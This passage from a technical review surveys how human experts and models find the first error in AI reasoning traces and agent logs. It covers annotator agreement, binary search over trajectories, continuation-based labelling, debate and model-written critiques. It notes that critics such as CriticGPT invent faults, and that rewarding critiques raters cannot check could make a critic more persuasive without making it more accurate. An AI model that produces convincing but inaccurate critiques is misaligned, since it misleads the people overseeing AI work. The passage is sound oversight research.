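| Qi and colleagues | Coding agents | κ = 0.674 | As above; 86 runs kept from 110 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Computer-use agents | 85.8% | Before discussion; raters were checking diagnoses that a model had proposed |

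The highest figure, 92%, comes from Uesato and colleagues, who selected their raters carefully. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. Fewer than a quarter passed. The researchers then gave 20% of the training problems to two raters and removed everyone whose agreement on these was below 75%, which discarded 21% of the training labels. They measured the 92% on the same doubly rated problems, which biases it upwards. They expect the bias to be small, because most raters agreed with their partners either nearly always or rarely. Even so, the figure is for the best fifth of the candidates, on some of the easiest material in the table.

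Agreement also depended on the type of solution. The model usually got the training problems wrong, and a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake. Flaws in solutions that reach the right answer are subtler, which is why kappa fell to 0.34 for those solutions. This disagreement had a large effect on the study's results. For one of the models, 7.9% of correct-answer solutions counted as having faulty reasoning if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

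#### Harder problems and longer records

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on difficulty, because they used the same procedure on all four sets of problems. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution independently. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution once three experts gave the same result. These are the shares on which the first three already agreed:

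| Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions with no error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as difficulty increases in both columns, but at every level it is much lower for faulty solutions. This is partly because experts who agree that a solution is wrong can still choose different steps as the first error, whereas experts who find no error all give the same answer.

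The percentages also leave out the solutions that the team discarded because no three of the five experts agreed. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the first three experts independently agreed on about 66% of the solutions that the team kept. Counting the roughly 30% that it discarded, they agreed on only about 46%, even though right and wrong are supposed to be clear in this kind of mathematics.

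Long trajectories could cause disagreement even among careful reviewers, because under the read-and-stop rule one false alarm ends the review. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and never misses a real error. If the first error is at step 18, they reach it only if they accept all 17 sound steps before it, which happens 71% of the time (0.98 to the power of 17). If the error is at step 60, they reach it 30% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both find the error at step 18 in about half of cases.

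False alarms can have trivial causes. In one solution that Uesato and colleagues publish, an annotator rejected a blank line before the final answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

Length is also one likely reason for the gap in rater agreement between the two sets of agent runs in *TrajErrBench*. The customer-service runs, from a benchmark of airline and retail tasks, averaged 29 steps, and the three raters reached a kappa of 0.91. The coding runs averaged 120 steps, and kappa was 0.674. The coding material was more technical too, so the gap can't be due to length alone.

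The lower figure still overstates agreement because it excludes the runs on which all three raters disagreed. Qi and colleagues annotated 110 coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two of three raters chose the same step. Pairs of raters agreed in 66.7% of comparisons on those 86, which implies that all three raters agreed on about 43 runs and only two agreed on the other 43. On the 24 excluded runs, each rater chose a different step. Over all 110 runs, pairs agreed in about 52% of comparisons.

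Before choosing a step, these raters also saw the details of the failed tests and the steps that three language models had proposed. If people lean towards the same suggestion, they will agree more often without being more accurate. Qi and colleagues found that the models' proposals matched the final human label at rates from 31% to 77%, and they point out that no single model determined the labels. But the 77% rate was for one model on the customer-service runs, where human agreement was also highest. Those errors may have been easy for everyone to see, or the suggestion may have led raters to choose the same step. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group of raters working without suggestions.

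#### Marks that need a judgement about what happened later

Agreement is lower when reviewers have to do more than find one error. For the sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues had three computer science undergraduates mark every local error and then say whether the agent had repaired it, it persisted, or nothing later depended on it. Kappa was 0.538 for marking the errors and 0.378 for judging what happened to them afterwards. The raters had to cite evidence for every judgement, so careless guessing probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

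These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because the raters, runs and number of possible answers differ. Still, they point to a problem with definitions that exclude repaired errors. Such definitions suit agents better than a rule to mark any mistake, but they make each mark depend on the judgement these raters agreed on least.

The three experts who annotated Who&When had similar doubts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked them to separate their certain marks from their uncertain ones, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their marks. The experts divided the logs among themselves, so only one person initially read each log. An expert's confidence is weaker evidence than a second person independently choosing the same step, so 15% to 30% may understate how many of the marks others would dispute.

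### What raises agreement, and what it costs

Screening reviewers takes less effort than other measures when many people could do the job. Lightman and colleagues gave each candidate 30 test questions and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work, removed labelers whose quality dropped too far, and used common mistakes to teach labelers. The tests took up part of the labeling effort. The project collected 1.09 million step labels and used about 800,000 for training. The rest came from quality-control questions or from tasks that labelers couldn't complete.

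This works for school mathematics. In a field with 20 qualified people, a team can't turn away three quarters of them.

Reference solutions make annotation faster and more consistent. The mathematicians who annotated *ProcessBench* only had to find errors, not solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which made their work slower and lower in quality. Zheng and colleagues then gave them the reference solutions, as Uesato and colleagues had done with their annotators, but told them to still check the model's solution step by step.

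A reviewer who has a reference solution may reject a valid method because it differs from the reference. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions for this reason, and supplied only final answers to help labelers clear up their own misunderstandings. Pandit and colleagues gave annotators the official solutions but told them that other approaches could be equally valid, and allowed them to use the internet, mathematical software and language models as aids. None of these teams measured how much the reference solutions helped. Nobody has a reference solution for the work that most needs expert oversight, such as a new proof or an unfamiliar piece of engineering.

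Discussion resolves many disagreements. Wang, Xie and Huo had two annotators mark every run for *TrajAudit* separately and then discuss their differences. If the two still disagreed, a third expert marked the run before joining the discussion, so that their arguments wouldn't influence the expert's first judgement. Sun and colleagues held the discussion in writing. Each annotator saw the conflicting marks and the reasons for them, and could accept one or argue against it. In a second round, annotators read the counterarguments and could change their minds.

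A final label reached this way is probably better than a single opinion, because someone who missed an error can recognise it once a colleague points it out. But agreement after discussion is no longer independent. The 72% to 92% that Sun and colleagues report is therefore weaker evidence of how clear the errors were than the kappa of 0.78 that *TrajAudit* calculated before any discussion.

Review takes a lot of expert time. In *Hard2Verify*, it added 70% to the time spent on grading. In *ProcessBench*, the solutions the team kept needed 3.5 experts on average, and most of those it discarded had presumably gone through five. Counting both, that would come to between five and six readings for every mark in the finished benchmark.

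Discarding disputed cases also leaves a gap in the data, because the trajectories on which experts disagree are likely to contain the subtle errors that a reward model would most need to learn about. A team can avoid this by keeping every mark, as In, Kim and colleagues did for multi-agent failures.

Benchmarks need reliable labels because other people will measure their systems against them. Training data can tolerate more noise, so money for training labels may be better spent on new trajectories than on second opinions. Uesato and colleagues gave only a fifth of their training problems to two raters, which was enough to identify unreliable raters, but they had every solution in the validation set marked twice and settled the disagreements themselves. A team that can pay for 300 readings could get 300 single marks, or about 54 that meet the standard of *ProcessBench*.

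## Searching for the first error by halving the trajectory

Reading forward takes longer the later the error comes. A reviewer who can judge the state of the work partway through may be able to skip most of that reading by checking the middle of the trajectory, keeping the half that must contain the error, and repeating. Programmers use this method, called *binary search*, to find the change that broke a program. Git, a widely used tool for tracking versions of code, has a "bisect" command that picks a version halfway between a working one and a broken one for the programmer to test.

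Suppose that a 64-step trajectory failed and that its first error is at step 23. At each check, the expert judges whether the work is still good at that step. The work is good before step 1 and bad after step 64, and every answer moves one of these two boundaries:

| Check | Step | Answer | Where the first error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | bad | 1–32 |
| 2 | 16 | good | 17–32 |
| 3 | 24 | bad | 17–24 |
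| 4 | 20 | good | 21–24 |
| 5 | 22 | good | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23 | bad | 23 |

Finding the first error in a trajectory of T steps takes about log₂ T checks, so 1,024 steps take ten. If the expert doesn't know whether the trajectory contains an error, they need one more check, at the last step.

### When halving saves reading

Halving saves work only under two conditions. The expert's verdict must change just once along the trajectory, from good to bad, so that a good verdict at step 16 rules out an error in any earlier step. The expert must also be able to judge a midpoint without reading the earlier steps.

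If judging step 32 means reading steps 1 to 32, the first check takes the expert nine steps past the error at step 23, where they would have stopped if reading forward. Halving then can't require less reading than going forward, wherever the error is, because the expert must read at least as far as the first error to establish that the work is bad there.

If the expert can judge each state by itself, halving takes six checks, while reading from the start takes 23 steps. Halving is less work if each check takes less work than reading 23/6, or about 3.8, steps. In longer trajectories, each check can take more work. If the error is at the same relative position in a 500-step log, at step 180, halving takes nine checks and is less work as long as each check takes less work than reading 20 steps.

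The expert can also combine the two methods. After the checks at steps 32 and 16, only steps 17 to 32 remain, and reading forward from step 17 reaches the error in seven steps. If a check takes as much effort as reading four steps, the total is equivalent to reading 15 steps, compared with 23 for reading from the start and 24 for six checks. Reading forward through a stretch of w steps takes about w/2 steps on average, and halving the stretch first reduces that to about w/4. If a check takes as much effort as reading c steps, another check is therefore worthwhile only while more than about 4c steps remain.

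#### Repaired errors

The two conditions are hard to meet together. The answer to "Has anything gone wrong so far?" changes only once, but an expert at step 32 has to read all 32 steps to give it. An expert may be able to tell from the current state alone whether the work is sound now, but that answer can change back if a later step repairs the error.

In the sales log, the work is unsound from step 4 to step 8 and again from step 15. An expert who halves the 30 steps checks step 15 (bad), step 7 (bad), step 3 (good), step 5 (bad) and step 4 (bad). They mark step 4, an error the agent later repaired. If the log had been two steps shorter, the expert would have checked step 14 (good) first, then steps 21, 17 and 15 (all bad), and marked step 15.

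Halving always ends at a change from good to bad, because it keeps a good state on one side and a bad state on the other. Agent logs often contain several such changes, and which one the expert finds depends on where the midpoints fall, so it may not be the first.

#### Work that an expert can judge from the middle

Halving often works for code, because its state is in files that tests can check. An agent that reorganises a working program should keep the existing tests passing, so an expert can run them on the files from step 32, say, without knowing how the agent got there. Tests for a new feature are less useful, since they fail at every step until the agent finishes the feature.

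An expert can check an intermediate result without reading its derivation if they know what the result should be. Someone who knows that the theatre has 408 seats downstairs can reject step 7 at a glance. In a proof, an expert may spot a counterexample to a lemma without reading how the model derived it. But a true lemma can have an invalid proof, and checking only the lemma would miss that error.

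Halving usually doesn't suit work that carries assumptions forward. A line in the middle of a proof may rely on a condition stated twenty lines earlier. Whether an agent should have offered a customer a refund may depend on what the customer said at the start.

A saved state can also leave out the error. Suppose an expert checks only the sales agent's files. The agent makes a mistaken assumption at step 15, but it exists only in the agent's reasoning. The files are intact until the agent overwrites the currency column at step 22, so halving ends there. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, contain the files and the transcript but not running processes or tool sessions. An expert who looked only at the files might not notice that a server had crashed or that a terminal was in the wrong directory.

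If nobody saved the state at step 32, someone has to rebuild it by rerunning the earlier commands. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents and compared every output and file change with the original record. They rebuilt 70 of 94 runs exactly. The others printed values that differed each time. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, gives network-dependent commands as another reason a replay can diverge.

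### When some checks are wrong

Plain halving cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the expert wrongly judges step 16 to be bad, the search ends somewhere in steps 1 to 16 and cannot reach step 23. If each check has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The simplest remedy is to repeat each check and take the majority answer. With three opinions per check, the chance of a wrong majority falls to 2.8%, and the whole search succeeds 84% of the time and requires up to 18 opinions. The third opinion is only necessary when the first two differ, so the average is about 13. With five opinions per check, the search succeeds 95% of the time and requires up to 30.

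Halving has the advantage of requiring fewer judgements than reading forward. At an error rate of 2% per judgement, six checks are all correct 89% of the time, while a forward reader correctly judges all 22 sound steps before the error only 64% of the time. Judging a midpoint may be harder than judging a single step, though, so the error rates may well differ.

#### Results on noisy binary search

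Mathematicians have studied this problem since at least 1974, when Burnashev and Zigangirov published a method that avoids repeating every check. The searcher keeps a probability for each possible position of the error and checks near the point that splits the total probability in half. Each answer shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out. With a 10% error rate, a "bad" answer at step 32 in the 64-step example puts 90% of the probability on steps 1 to 32, so the next check is near step 18 instead of step 16. If later answers contradict the first one, the search can move to the second half.

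Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, proved that a method of this kind finds a target among n equally likely positions with probability at least 1 − δ after an average of at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / I(p)

checks. Here p is the error rate, and I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, in bits. At p = 0.1, an answer carries 0.53 bits. For 64 steps and 95% confidence, the formula gives 25 checks. Increasing the length to 4,096 steps adds about 11 more.

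Ben-Or and Hassidim had published similar results earlier, but Dereniowski and colleagues found two serious problems in their proofs. *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning*, by Ben-Or and Hassidim, also generalises the search to questions with more than two answers. For example, an expert could look at three saved states at once and say which of four stretches contains the first error. Searching 64 steps this way would take three rounds if every answer were right.

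*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do much better on long lists, since any method needs at least about (1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) checks on average. The proof also shows that greater confidence requires more comparisons with the target's immediate neighbours. For an expert, this would mean repeated checks just before and just after the suspected error.

These results assume that every check is equally reliable. In practice, a fault may be subtle at the step where it occurs but obvious 30 steps later, when everything is going wrong. Karp and Kleinberg introduced a model for such cases, in which the probability of a "bad" answer rises along the list and the searcher looks for the point where it crosses a threshold. Finding that point to within a margin ε in probability takes on the order of log n / ε² checks.

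Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats simple repetition only for lists longer than 10 to the power of 10¹¹. Gretta and Price's own algorithm beat repetition in tests on lists of 1,000 or more items. For a trajectory of tens or hundreds of steps, asking several experts and taking the majority is therefore sensible. Taking up to five opinions on each step tested, and stopping once three agree, reaches 95% with about 20 checks on average, which compares well with the 25-check guarantee.

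All of these calculations assume that mistakes are independent. An expert who misses a subtle flaw once will probably miss it again, so the repeated checks have to come from different people. Even using different people doesn't help if most of them would miss the flaw.

### Testing a midpoint by continuing from it

For problems with a known answer, a model can replace the expert at each check. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which cuts a wrong solution at the midpoint and has a model complete the first half k times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first.

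In one of the paper's examples, some completions succeed from step 4 and from step 6, but none from step 7, so the first error is at step 7. For a solution of M steps, the search takes on the order of k log M completions, compared with kM when testing every step. The researchers used k = 8 and aimed to divide solutions into 16 pieces, so a search would take about 32 completions instead of 128.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million training examples and the step-by-step method produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. Most of that gap probably comes from OmegaPRM also storing every completion in a tree and searching the wrong ones for further errors, because halving alone can't explain a difference that large.

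The test can be wrong in both directions. A model may notice a mistake in the first half and repair it, so that a faulty prefix passes. On a hard problem, all eight completions from a correct prefix may fail. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time from a correct prefix and 5% of the time from a faulty one. With eight completions, the correct prefix fails the test 17% of the time and the faulty prefix passes 34% of the time. With sixteen, the correct prefix fails only 3% of the time, but the faulty prefix passes 56% of the time. More sampling therefore can't fix a rule that accepts a prefix after one success. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy, and they left out questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

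*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced EpicPRM, which uses a different rule. It divides the estimated chance of success after a step by the chance when starting from the bare problem, and counts the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If the model in the example above solves the bare problem 20% of the time, the faulty prefix has a ratio of 0.25 and is counted as wrong, while the correct one has a ratio of 1 and passes.

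EpicPRM also moves the first check. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones. The search therefore starts a quarter of the solution's length before the midpoint for hard problems and a quarter after it for easy ones. The researchers compared three methods on the same 800 faulty solutions:

| Method | Steps tested | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
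| In order from the start | 4,204 | 76.7 million |
| Halving | 2,620 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 27.3 million |

Halving reduced the number of tests by 38%, and moving the starting point reduced the remainder by only another 3%. Most of EpicPRM's advantage over plain halving came from taking fewer samples on easy problems. The solutions averaged ten steps, and Sun, Du and colleagues expect a better starting point to help more on longer solutions.

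When models do the checking, halving can be applied to far more solutions than people could check. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applied this method to about 553,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems with images.

#### Agents that lose their chances gradually

Shen and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that fix bugs in real software. They restarted failed runs from saved states and used the task's own tests to estimate the chance of success from each state. They first ran eight continuations from each state, with the states spaced five or ten steps apart. Where the estimate fell by at least 0.25 between neighbouring states, they repeatedly halved the interval until they located the drop. They then increased the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32.

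This took about 276 continuations per failed run and didn't locate the error reliably. In simulations based on the curves for 47 runs, the procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. One reason is sampling noise, since an estimate from 32 continuations has a standard error of about 0.08, which is large relative to a drop of 0.3. The other reason is that in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step responsible for half of the loss. A better search won't help much with these runs, because they may have no step that clearly deserves to be marked.

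Only two of the 47 curves showed a clear recovery, although agents often repair their mistakes. The chance of success already takes likely repairs into account, so if an agent nearly always notices that it has opened the wrong file, opening the file barely lowers that chance. The chance of success therefore comes closer to changing in only one direction than the soundness of the current work does, but estimating it requires many restarts from every point.

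### Halving and coarse-to-fine search with language models

Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three ways of having a language model find the decisive error in the Who&When logs. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake. In the third, it reads the whole log, chooses the half that contains the error, then reads only that half and chooses again. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the 58 longer logs, which average about 52 steps.

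| Method | Tokens per log | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 17,106 | 4.4% | 43.1% |
| Halving | 34,659 | 6.9% | 36.2% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 7.9% | 33.6% |

Halving nearly matched the step-by-step method's exact accuracy while using 40% of the tokens. But with only 58 logs, a difference of one percentage point is less than one log. All three methods also did badly. On the shorter logs, halving and reading step by step averaged about 20%, while random guessing would have scored 19%.

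This form of halving requires more reading than a single pass, because the model reads the full log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, for a total approaching twice the log's length. The token counts match this almost exactly. The model also can't recover from a wrong choice, because it never sees the discarded half again. If the choices were independent, an accuracy of 6.9% after about six of them would mean that each was right about 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

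Newer models can change the ranking. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results from earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 4, after a single pass through the whole log, found the exact step in 38.8% of the shorter logs and 18.9% of the longer ones.

FALAT narrows its search from broad summaries to single steps. It first has a model describe how the task should go, given the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. The model doesn't see the intermediate steps yet, so their flawed reasoning can't influence it. FALAT then cuts the log into consecutive windows and summarises each at two levels of detail. It compares the broad summaries with the expected course to find suspicious stages, uses the detailed ones to pick out steps within those stages, and checks the original text for evidence.

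Next, it works out how the suspicious steps depend on one another. It drops any step that only continues an earlier error, was corrected by a later step, or produced output that was never used. It keeps up to three candidates and has the model judge whether correcting each one would have led to the right result. Finally, it compares the chosen step with its neighbours up to two steps away.

The best accuracy was 46.0% on the shorter logs and 29.1% on the longer ones, each achieved with a different underlying model. The summaries contributed most. When Rafi and colleagues removed them from a version based on GPT-5.4-Mini, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 31.7% on the shorter logs and from 22.2% to 17.2% on the longer ones.

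With FALAT, a model still has to read the whole trajectory, because it summarises every window. A human expert could save time by reading the summaries and opening only the suspicious stages, but a summary may leave out the error. For example, "the agent added up the sales" would hide the currency mistake at step 15. Because FALAT summarises each window separately, it can also miss a dependency between distant steps, as the researchers point out.

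### Two parties and a referee

Halving is easier for the expert when two parties disagree about the work. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this approach for outsourced computing in *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers* (2011). A client with a weak computer gives the same job to two servers, at least one of which is honest. If they return different results, the client asks both for the state of the computation at the midpoint. If the two states match, the dispute is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. The client repeats this until it reaches a single step where the servers agree on the state before but not after. It then carries out that step itself to learn which server was wrong.

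In the theatre problem, suppose a second solver follows the same plan but gets 168 at step 6. The two solvers agree after step 5 but disagree after step 7 (398 seats against 408) and after step 6, so the referee only has to multiply 7 by 24.

This procedure removes the main obstacle to halving, because the referee only compares two reports of a midpoint and never judges the midpoint itself. It also tolerates repaired errors. The search may end at a disagreement later than the first, but any step where the parties go from agreement to disagreement shows that one of them got it wrong. To mark the first error, however, the referee would still need the reports to go from agreement to disagreement only once, with no return to agreement.

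Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed a related arrangement for AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers until the argument narrows to a point that a human judge can assess, and the judge then decides between them. The paper uses an analogy with complexity theory to show how much this could help. A judge with limited time who checks a single proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

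Expert work rarely has the exact states that make the server protocol reliable. Two programs that carry out the same instructions should pass through identical states, but two good mathematicians may prove a theorem in different ways, and two agents may fix the same bug in different files, so the first difference between their trajectories doesn't show that either made an error. The second party would have to examine the first party's trajectory instead of producing its own, and judge correctly at each midpoint whether the work was still sound. If an honest second party knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which half contains the flaw, the search can continue in the wrong half before the referee sees a step.

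No published study seems to have timed human experts who located errors by halving, either alone or as referees between two parties. The hours reported for Who&When cover ordinary annotation. Annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026), which deals with failed search agents, follow causes instead of midpoints. Their instructions are to trace the wrong answer back through its claims and sources, then read forward to the first harmful commitment. Without timings, nobody knows how often an expert could judge a midpoint in less time than it takes to read 3.8 steps.

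## Written critiques that point to faulty steps

Reading forward and halving both produce a step number. A written critique also records what else the expert learned about the error. It takes longer to write, but it gives a training system more information.

### What a critique adds to a step number

A full critique of the theatre solution might read: "Step 6 contains an arithmetic slip. 7 × 20 is 140 and 7 × 4 is 28, so 7 × 24 is 168, not 158. Steps 7, 9 and 10 use the wrong product, but step 8 is sound." A training system can extract five things from it:

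| Part | In the theatre critique | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Step 6 | Penalise that step, or restart just before it |
| Type of error | Arithmetic slip | Warn a model about such errors before it tries again |
| Evidence | 140 + 28 = 168 | Let a second reviewer check the critique |
| Replacement | 7 × 24 = 168 | Pair it with the original step as a good and a bad continuation |
| Consequences | Steps 7, 9 and 10 inherit the error | Spare step 8 |

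A "6" with no evidence could come from a careful calculation or a guess. Evidence lets other people check a critique without repeating the whole review.

Critiques are harder to process than numbers because people phrase them differently. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method that brings human critiques into reward modelling, includes a prompt for a model to split a critique into single claims. The model must quote the exact words behind each claim, and must not correct mistakes or add its own reasons.

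*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) tests annotators' critiques of video captions by checking whether they guide a model to the right final caption. Each critique therefore has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. A first-error critique deliberately covers only one error, but a similar test could work. If a model is given the critique of step 6 and still gets 3,270, either the critique was unclear or the model ignored it.

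A written critique can be much more useful than a step number to whoever has to act on it. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024), teachers looked for the first error in 1,002 school mathematics solutions that a language model had written in the role of a student. The researchers then built tutors in which one model checks the solution and another writes the reply. Replies targeted the error most closely and contained the fewest false statements when the checking model passed on a written description of the error or a comparison with a reference solution. A step number or a broad error category helped less. Replies also improved much more when the checking model had found the right error.

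### Corrections by people

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) requires annotators to rewrite whatever they mark as incorrect. In its 485 tasks, a model has to combine tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a source of stock prices. At each step the model writes a thought, chooses a tool and fills in the tool's input. A human annotator marks each of these parts as correct or incorrect and rewrites any incorrect part, and the model then continues from the corrected version.

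In the theatre solution, an annotator would change 158 to 168 at step 6, and the model would then probably write 408 at step 7 and reach 3,420. Correcting the error before the model continues avoids the question of how to label steps that build on an error, because each step follows only correct steps. The annotator can also catch a second, unrelated error, which a first-error mark would miss.

This method requires the annotator to read the whole trajectory, write the corrections and work alongside the model as it runs. The model also takes the later steps with human help, so they may differ from what it would do alone.

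Each rewrite gives a pair of steps, one wrong and one right, that follow the same prefix. Nath and colleagues used these pairs to test models as judges. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the human rewrite 80% of the time, GPT-4o 73% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 58%, where guessing would give 50%. All three models date from 2024. People annotated only the benchmark, and a language model labelled and rewrote the examples used to train reward models.

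Having to write a correction can make reviewers less willing to report an error. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked AI-generated annotations of emissions tables. When they had to correct every annotation they rejected, they made fewer corrections, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Fewer false alarms help in first-error marking, but a reviewer who misses the first error will mark a later step or none.

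### Showing a model's critique to a human reviewer

Writing a good critique from scratch is slow. Contractors in an OpenAI study of code review took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. A model can draft one much faster, leaving the human only to check it. This saves effort if confirming a named fault is easier than finding one, as it often is with a bug in a program.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. They trained models on critiques written by people, then asked labelers to look for flaws with and without the models' critiques. Labelers found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When people had deliberately written misleading summaries with a known flaw, labelers with critiques found that flaw 50% more often.

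*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) moved to real programming tasks with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether each caught the bug, missed anything severe, invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on that model. Because the contractors knew about a real bug, they could more easily tell a critique that caught it from one that only sounded knowledgeable.

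Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% of cases on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to shorter human reviews, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some people could surely have outperformed the models of the time.

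#### Invented and trivial faults

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems, but they also contained more invented and trivial ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off by sampling 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + w × number of passages criticised,

where a larger w favours longer critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments, and less often added their own.

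False alarms are especially harmful when a reviewer has to mark the first error. If a critique lists five faults and one is invented, a developer repairing the code loses a little time. But if the invented fault is the earliest of the five and the reviewer accepts it, the reviewer marks the wrong step, even though the critique also names the real error. A trivial complaint can cause the same mistake. Step 3 of the theatre solution leaves 17 × 24 unevaluated, and a reviewer who agreed that this was a fault would mark step 3 instead of step 6.

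Critics invent some faults because of how researchers pose the task. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used a separate score to estimate whether the answer had any flaws. A critic that looks for the first error needs to be able to report that there is none.

#### Persuasive mistakes and incomplete searches

A reviewer can dismiss a false claim about 7 × 24 in seconds, but checking one about an unfamiliar theorem or software library takes more work. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. If raters reward critiques they can't check, training could make the critic more convincing without making it more accurate.

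Later studies give mixed evidence on how much critiques help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people worked on questions that a model answered better than they did. On Chinese college-entrance mathematics, a small model was right 46% of the time. People who critiqued its answers reached 53%, and those who critiqued the model's critiques reached 56%. On an English test with a larger model, people took an average of 22 minutes to answer the questions and 15 to assess critiques of critiques. But two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) showed that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know that an AI system is usually right.

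Several reviewers who see the same critique may also stop judging independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial with a paper submitted to a machine learning conference. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from a single AI critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The task was less work for them, but they had reservations about the critique's reliability. The critique may have narrowed the range by settling real disagreements or by anchoring everyone to the same view, but four ratings are too few to tell which.

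Reviewers may also stop looking after they see one fault. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, for every ten flaws that unassisted labelers found, assisted labelers found about 15, with about ten coming from the model's critiques and five from their own search. The model may have listed flaws that the labelers would have found anyway, or the labelers may have searched less.

Relying on a critique is a serious risk in first-error review because the critique can be correct and still name the wrong step. "Step 9 is wrong: the takings should be 6,720" is true, but the first error is at step 6. A reviewer who confirms the claim and looks no further will mark step 9. As a precaution, the reviewer can enter a mark before seeing the critique and change it afterwards if the critique is convincing, as the third annotator in *TrajAudit* did before joining the discussion.

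### Finding an error and correcting it

Models can sometimes correct an error they can't find. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 solutions to simple reasoning tasks, such as sorting words and keeping track of shuffled objects, with the first error marked in each faulty solution. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, located the first error or correctly reported that there was none in only 53% of cases. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly with one another on the tasks they marked.

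To test correction, the researchers cut each faulty solution just before the marked step. Without an explanation of the error, the model wrote a new version of that step, with up to eight attempts to get something different, and then finished the solution. Across the five tasks, this corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut at a random step. It also spoiled up to 11% of answers that had been right despite a faulty step. When the researchers simulated less reliable locators, the gains outweighed the losses on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time.

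The 53% figure comes from 2023 models, and training can now improve a model's ability to find its own errors. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model diagnose its own failed runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. During training, the share of runs in which it came within one step of the reference location rose from 57% to 76%. Coming within one step is a looser standard than an exact match, and the model could also read feedback from the environment. Finding the right location still mattered a great deal, since new attempts succeeded 85% of the time when the model had found it and 43% when it had not.

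### From a critique to a training update

In all three methods below, a model writes the critiques. The methods differ in how much of each critique the policy receives and in what happens when a critique points to the wrong step.

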